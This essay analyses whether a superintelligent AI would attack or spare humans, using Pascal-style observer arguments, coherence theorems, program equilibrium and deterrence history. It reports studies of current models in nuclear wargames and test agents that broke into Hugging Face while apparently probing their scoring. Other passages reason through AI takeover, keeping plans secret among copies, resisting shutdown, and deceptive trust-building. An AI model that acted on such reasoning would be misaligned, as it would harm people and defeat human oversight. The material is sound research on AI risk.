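Suppose an AI thinks there is one chance in a million that an observer, such as an alien civilization, a simulator or a distant trading partner, will reward it for sparing humans. The reward would be worth 1% of everything the AI could otherwise achieve, so its expected value is 0.000001 × 0.01, or 100 parts in ten billion. If sparing humans delays the AI by a year and the delay loses it 2 parts in ten billion, it still gains 98 parts in ten billion on average, even though it will almost certainly get no reward.

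This is similar to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. It faces the same objection, which is that an equally unlikely observer might reward the opposite. For example, a misaligned AI elsewhere might reward others for eliminating any species that could build a competitor to it. The table adds an observer who offers the same 1% for killing humans.

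| Chance of an observer who rewards killing | Expected gain from sparing humans (parts in ten billion) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98 |
| 0.5 in a million | 48 |
| 0.98 in a million | 0 |
| 1 in a million | −2 |
| 1.5 in a million | −52 |

If the two observers are equally likely, their effects cancel out and the AI is left with what it would ordinarily lose by sparing humans. The merciful observer has to be about 2% more likely than the other to change the decision. In the last row, the AI would have reason to kill people even if it lost nothing by leaving them alone.

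There is some reason to think the merciful observer is more likely. Matolcsi argues that the descendants of a species like ours would have an unusually strong interest in simulating this moment in history, and some people have already said they would reward mercy. An observer who wanted humans dead would seldom need to offer a reward, because an indifferent AI would often kill them anyway. But Soares had seen no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being kind to humans, and Nelson warned that other simulation arguments might overwhelm his own. A 2% difference between two one-in-a-million guesses is also far too small for anyone to estimate reliably.

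An AI might sensibly refuse to act on such small probabilities, since anyone could manipulate it by inventing an observer. Matolcsi published his plan partly so that a future AI would read it and take it as evidence that someone will reward mercy. Someone else could just as easily publish a promise to reward an AI that shows no mercy.

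## Whether a superintelligence would be the rational player the models describe

All the models discussed so far assume an agent that ranks outcomes consistently, acts as one player and chooses from a known list of moves. An AI that slowed its growth because of a one-in-a-million chance that an observer existed would be reasoning exactly as the models assume, which people rarely do. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do, but its intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that it would fit the models better.

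### Consistent preferences

Suppose an AI prefers a data centre in Norway to one in Texas, one in Texas to one in India, and one in India to one in Norway. It owns the one in India. For a fee of 1 each time, a trader offers to swap India for Texas, then Texas for Norway, then Norway for India. The AI accepts every offer because it prefers what it gets. It ends up with the data centre it started with and has lost 3. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the trader can repeat it until the AI has no money left.

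Coherence arguments generalise from such examples. The philosopher Elliott Thornley frames the question as whether advanced AIs will satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, even if only to be indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This rules out circles.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.
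- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. According to the coherence argument, a trader could lead any agent that breaks an axiom into a sure loss, and a superintelligence wouldn't let that happen.

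Riley Harris, summarising a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, divides this reasoning into three claims: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an agent that maximises expected utility will do. Bales argues that all three are false.

The second claim fails because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Suppose an AI would pay 1 to remove any risk of its own destruction, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. It gets something for its money each time, so it never suffers a sure loss, though its choices may look foolish. The earlier formula for when to attack doesn't work for such an AI. If cooperating were completely safe, it would refuse a takeover with a 99.9999% chance of success, whatever it stood to gain. If cooperating carried a 1% risk of destruction, it would attack whenever an attack was less risky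 than that, even if it gained nothing else.

The first claim is more plausible, since developers and competitors will tend to remove weaknesses that lose an AI money or power. But a very capable system could still have weaknesses that do no harm because nobody ever offers the trades that would exploit them. Knowing that an AI maximises a utility function doesn't help much in predicting its behaviour unless we also know what it values, because some utility function fits almost any behaviour. For example, an observer could explain the circular trades by supposing that the AI values each trade at more than the fee.

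In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (writing as EJT) denies that the theorems behind the argument exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what follows if an agent satisfies their axioms, but not that an agent that breaks them will lose anything. One reader objected that Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that connects avoiding some kind of loss with some kind of consistency.

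Completeness is probably the easiest axiom to give up. Suppose an AI has no settled way to weigh theorems against forests. It swaps a plan that yields ten theorems for one that saves a forest, then swaps that for a plan that yields nine theorems. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with nine theorems when it could have kept ten. It can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. It would then keep the forest, and its preferences would still be incomplete.

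This matters for whether an AI would resist being shut down. In Saklakov's model, the AI accepts a loss to prevent a shutdown because it prefers more periods of reward to fewer. An AI with no preference between running for ten periods and running for a thousand would have no reason to do so, and the money-pump argument doesn't show that it would be making a mistake. It is unclear whether anyone can train an AI to lack that preference.

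An AI with inconsistent preferences wouldn't necessarily be safe. It could have incomplete or circular preferences about data centres and still clearly prefer a takeover to cooperation, and a decision to attack requires only that one comparison.

### One player or many

Developers can run one AI system as thousands of copies. Suppose a takeover depends on secrecy, and each of 100 copies has a 1% chance of reporting the plan to humans. If the copies decide independently, the plan has a 37% chance of staying secret. With 1000 copies, that chance falls to about one in 23,000. But identical copies with the same information will tend to make the same choice. In the extreme case, either all report the plan or none does, so the plan has a 99% chance of staying secret however many copies there are.

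Copies can also have conflicting interests, even though they have the same code. They are rivals if each wants only its own reward, but they share a goal if each wants more paperclips to exist.

AIs with different goals might oppose each other, and humans could ally with some of them. Goldstein recommends making AIs that differ widely in the hope that this will happen. The alliance would last only as long as the AIs on both sides could not make a better agreement with each other.

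### Payoffs and moves outside the table

Another assumption is that payoffs stay fixed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI might rewrite its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising, threatening and resisting blackmail. The new goals would influence others only if others could at least partly see them.

In Thompson's zinc game, humans lose 6 if they ignore a theft and 3 if they punish it, so they would punish it, and the AI therefore buys the zinc. Suppose the AI first rewrites itself to value revenge so highly that it would respond to any punishment by inflicting another 4 units of damage on humans. Humans would now lose 7 by punishing a theft, so they ignore it. The AI gets 8 from stealing rather than 5 from buying, and never has to take revenge.

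The same ability could also prevent a war. If an AI that was growing stronger could change its goals so that it wanted to keep a promise of an even split, and humans could verify the change, Powell's commitment problem would disappear. At present, humans can't read an AI's goals well enough to verify such a change.

Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same goals, because some goals are better than others for influencing rivals. An AI's final goals would then depend partly on whom it had bargained with. Humans too weak to bargain would have little effect on those goals.

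The list of moves can change too. The first game between an AI and humanity had one peaceful equilibrium and one violent one. Suppose the AI thinks of a third move, such as persuading its operators to put it in charge of their other systems. If this move is worth 7 to the AI when humans keep it running and 5 when they try to shut it down, it is better than both original moves in either case. The AI would then abandon both original equilibria, so an analyst who solved the original game correctly would still be wrong about what the AI will do.

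Jervis's *Rational Deterrence* describes a similar ambiguity in research on human leaders. Calling a policy rational may mean that it was the best the leader thought of, or the best the leader could have adopted. An analyst would probably know of fewer options than a superintelligence would. The analyst would then be in a worse position than a beginner at chess, who can't foresee a master's best moves but knows which moves are legal.

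### Agreements between programs

Peace could be easier to reach if players could read each other's decision procedures before choosing, an option that most payoff tables omit and only software can use fully. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program to act for them, where each program can read the other's text before it chooses. The idea relies on von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

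In Salib and Goldstein's first prisoner's dilemma, peace is worth 3000 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1000, while a lone attacker gets 5000 and its victim gets 0. Suppose the two sides meet only once, and each submits a program that keeps the peace if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

The two texts match, so both programs keep the peace and each side gets 3000. If one side had submitted a different program, the texts would have differed, the other side's program would have attacked, and the side that changed would have got at most 1000. Neither side can gain by changing, so peace is an equilibrium, although attacking is the dominant strategy in the original game. A program that always kept the peace wouldn't achieve this, because the other side could attack it and get 5000. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so the two sides still have to settle on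 the right program.

Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any result the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. In this game, that minimum is 1000. The result can be very unequal. For example, the agreed program could have the AI attack half the time while humans always keep the peace, which would give the AI 4000 on average and humans 1500. Humans would still do worse by submitting a different program, because the AI would then attack every time.

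A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if its opponent's code contains one extra space. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used mathematical logic to design programs that can cooperate without having identical code. One such program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. When two of these programs meet, a result called Löb's theorem implies that each will find its proof, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

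Humans may be unable to take part because they have no source code to show. They could publish a law that commits them to peace, but they could also repeal it. They would also have trouble reading the AI's program, since current AI systems consist of billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like ordinary instructions. A superintelligence might also show people one program and run another.

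Even if the AI could predict humans' choice perfectly, attacking would still be its dominant strategy as long as humans could learn nothing about its choice, so they would attack too. Humans could ask another AI to check the first AI's program and submit one for them, but they would need to be able to trust that other AI.

AIs with different goals could make binding agreements with each other. If the rival AIs in Thompson's "market for theft" could read each other's code, they could agree to stop competing for people, and each would know that the others would punish it for breaking the agreement. They would then act as a single player towards humans.

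### The record with human states

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether rational models describe even human leaders. According to rational deterrence theory, a state attacks if it expects to do better by attacking than by leaving things as they are, allowing for the chance that the defender will fight. Critics who studied individual crises found leaders who badly misread each other.

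Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* gives several examples of leaders misjudging how others would respond to a threat or an attack. President Theodore Roosevelt threatened to send troops to Cuba if the factions fighting there raided American property. Both factions thought American intervention would help them, so they started harassing Americans. Japan's leaders were sure that the United States would fight after Pearl Harbor, but many expected a limited war and then a settlement. In the 1960s, American officials tried hard to make their threats against North Vietnam credible, but they didn't see that North Vietnam would rather fight the threatened war than give up on reunification. Humans could make the same kind of mistake with an AI, for example by threatening to delete one copy of a system that didn't care how many copies it had.

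Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, reply that such case studies are too biased to test the theory. A crisis usually begins because deterrence has already failed to some extent, so studying only crises is like judging a vaccine by the people who caught the disease. The choice and coding of cases can also change the result. One study counts the 1958 Quemoy crisis as a success for deterrence, another as a failure, and a third leaves it out. Achen and Snidal disagree about whether leaders often calculate expected utilities, but both hold that the theory only needs leaders to act as if they did.

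Jervis accepts that many of the case-study findings are consistent with some rational theories, but argues that many other findings are not, because leaders often choose poor policies and behave inconsistently. He adds that rational theories take an actor's values and beliefs as given, and that only research on the actor can show what those are.

The two camps disagreed even about a single list of crises. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett identified 58 cases in which one state threatened to defend another, and judged that the threat worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only ten cases as real tests of deterrence, with at most two successes. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon, 2002) attributes the difference to how states get into crises. A state that challenges a defender it knows to be firm must want something badly, so a threat made after the challenge will often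 fail. Lebow and Stein kept the cases in which the threats were credible, which are the cases most likely to end in failure.

The table shows how this could work, with invented numbers.

| | Firm defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| Possible challengers | 100 | 100 |
| Start a crisis | 10 | 60 |
| Back down after a threat | 2 | 36 |
| Attack | 8 | 24 |

In a study of crises alone, the firm defender's threats work 20% of the time and the weak defender's 60%. But the firm defender suffers only a third as many attacks. Similarly, an AI that openly defied humans would probably have already allowed for their response, so a threat by then might come too late. Deterrence would have to work earlier, when its successes would be hard to see.

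Signorino and Tarar (2006) fitted a model of both sides' decisions to past deterrence crises. It matched more than 96% of attackers' actions and more than 93% of outcomes. Matching past cases is easier than predicting new ones, but the result suggests that strategic models can describe states well. No such model can be fitted to a superintelligence, because there are no past crises involving one.

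Classical deterrence theory is also logically inconsistent. *Perfect Deterrence Theory* illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 4 and its victim gets 2. Mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium, because either side could get 4 by attacking. To explain why nuclear powers have held back, the classical theory has to assume that they are rational when threatened and irrational when threatening mutual destruction. A consistently rational AI couldn't make such a threat credible unless it rewrote its goals or gave up control of its response.

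A superintelligence might avoid many of the misperceptions that Jervis found, in which case rational models would fit it better than they fit states. But his point about values is a bigger problem for AI. Historians can study a leader's letters and assume the leader had ordinary human fears, but they would have no comparable starting point for an AI's goals.

### Current AI systems in strategic games

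In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, announced their intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

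In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. The opponent backed off after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as attacks. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

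The table shows how often each model beat the other two.

| Model | Games without a deadline | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 38% |

GPT-5.2 usually held back when there was no deadline, but used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Payne suspects that the model's training against harmful responses raised its threshold for escalation without making escalation impossible. The change might also have been rational, because a player on the last turn doesn't have to fear the retaliation that would deter it earlier. A model that was cautious throughout a long test could therefore act very differently once retaliation was no longer possible. Deadlines differed by scenario, and some scenarios had none, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

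At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, it acted more aggressively than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Payne interprets this as Claude deliberately building trust and then exploiting it. If he is right, an AI's record of keeping small promises to humans would be weak evidence that it would keep large ones.

The games between copies show that using the same model for both sides doesn't make them one player. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4, and one had defeated the other by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. In both games, the instructions gave the copies opposing roles. Unlike Hofstadter's superrational players, Claude's copies evidently didn't treat their similarity as a reason to cooperate.

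The design probably encouraged escalation. The rules measured success by territory, not deaths, and some instructions told a leader that the opportunity might not come again. Payne suggests that Gemini deliberately cultivated a reputation for unpredictability. But the instructions for one of the two states described its leader as unpredictable and "intuitive with bravado", and Gemini repeated this phrase when explaining its choices. Payne points out that the models kept their distinctive styles in both roles, which suggests that the instructions don't fully explain those styles. With only 21 games, though, the differences between models are uncertain.

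Payne had no human players, but he cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and others that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which models made nearly 32,000 choices. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them. Payne sees similar styles in the newer models that played his nuclear game.

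These experiments can't show how a superintelligence would treat humans. The opponents were roughly equal in strength, and the models were instructed to play fictional leaders. Newer models have since replaced all three, as Payne expected. The results do show that existing systems can bluff and plan around what an opponent believes, and a much stronger system could presumably do this better. They also suggest that a model may not act on the payoffs a researcher has in mind. GPT-5.2 repeatedly accepted defeat when it could have tried to win by escalating, perhaps because it gave more weight to avoiding nuclear war than to winning.

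An AI can also do harm without any strategic aim against humans. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. A payoff table in which an AI chooses between attacking humanity and leaving it alone would not have covered this danger, because the agents apparently broke into the company while trying to solve a different problem.
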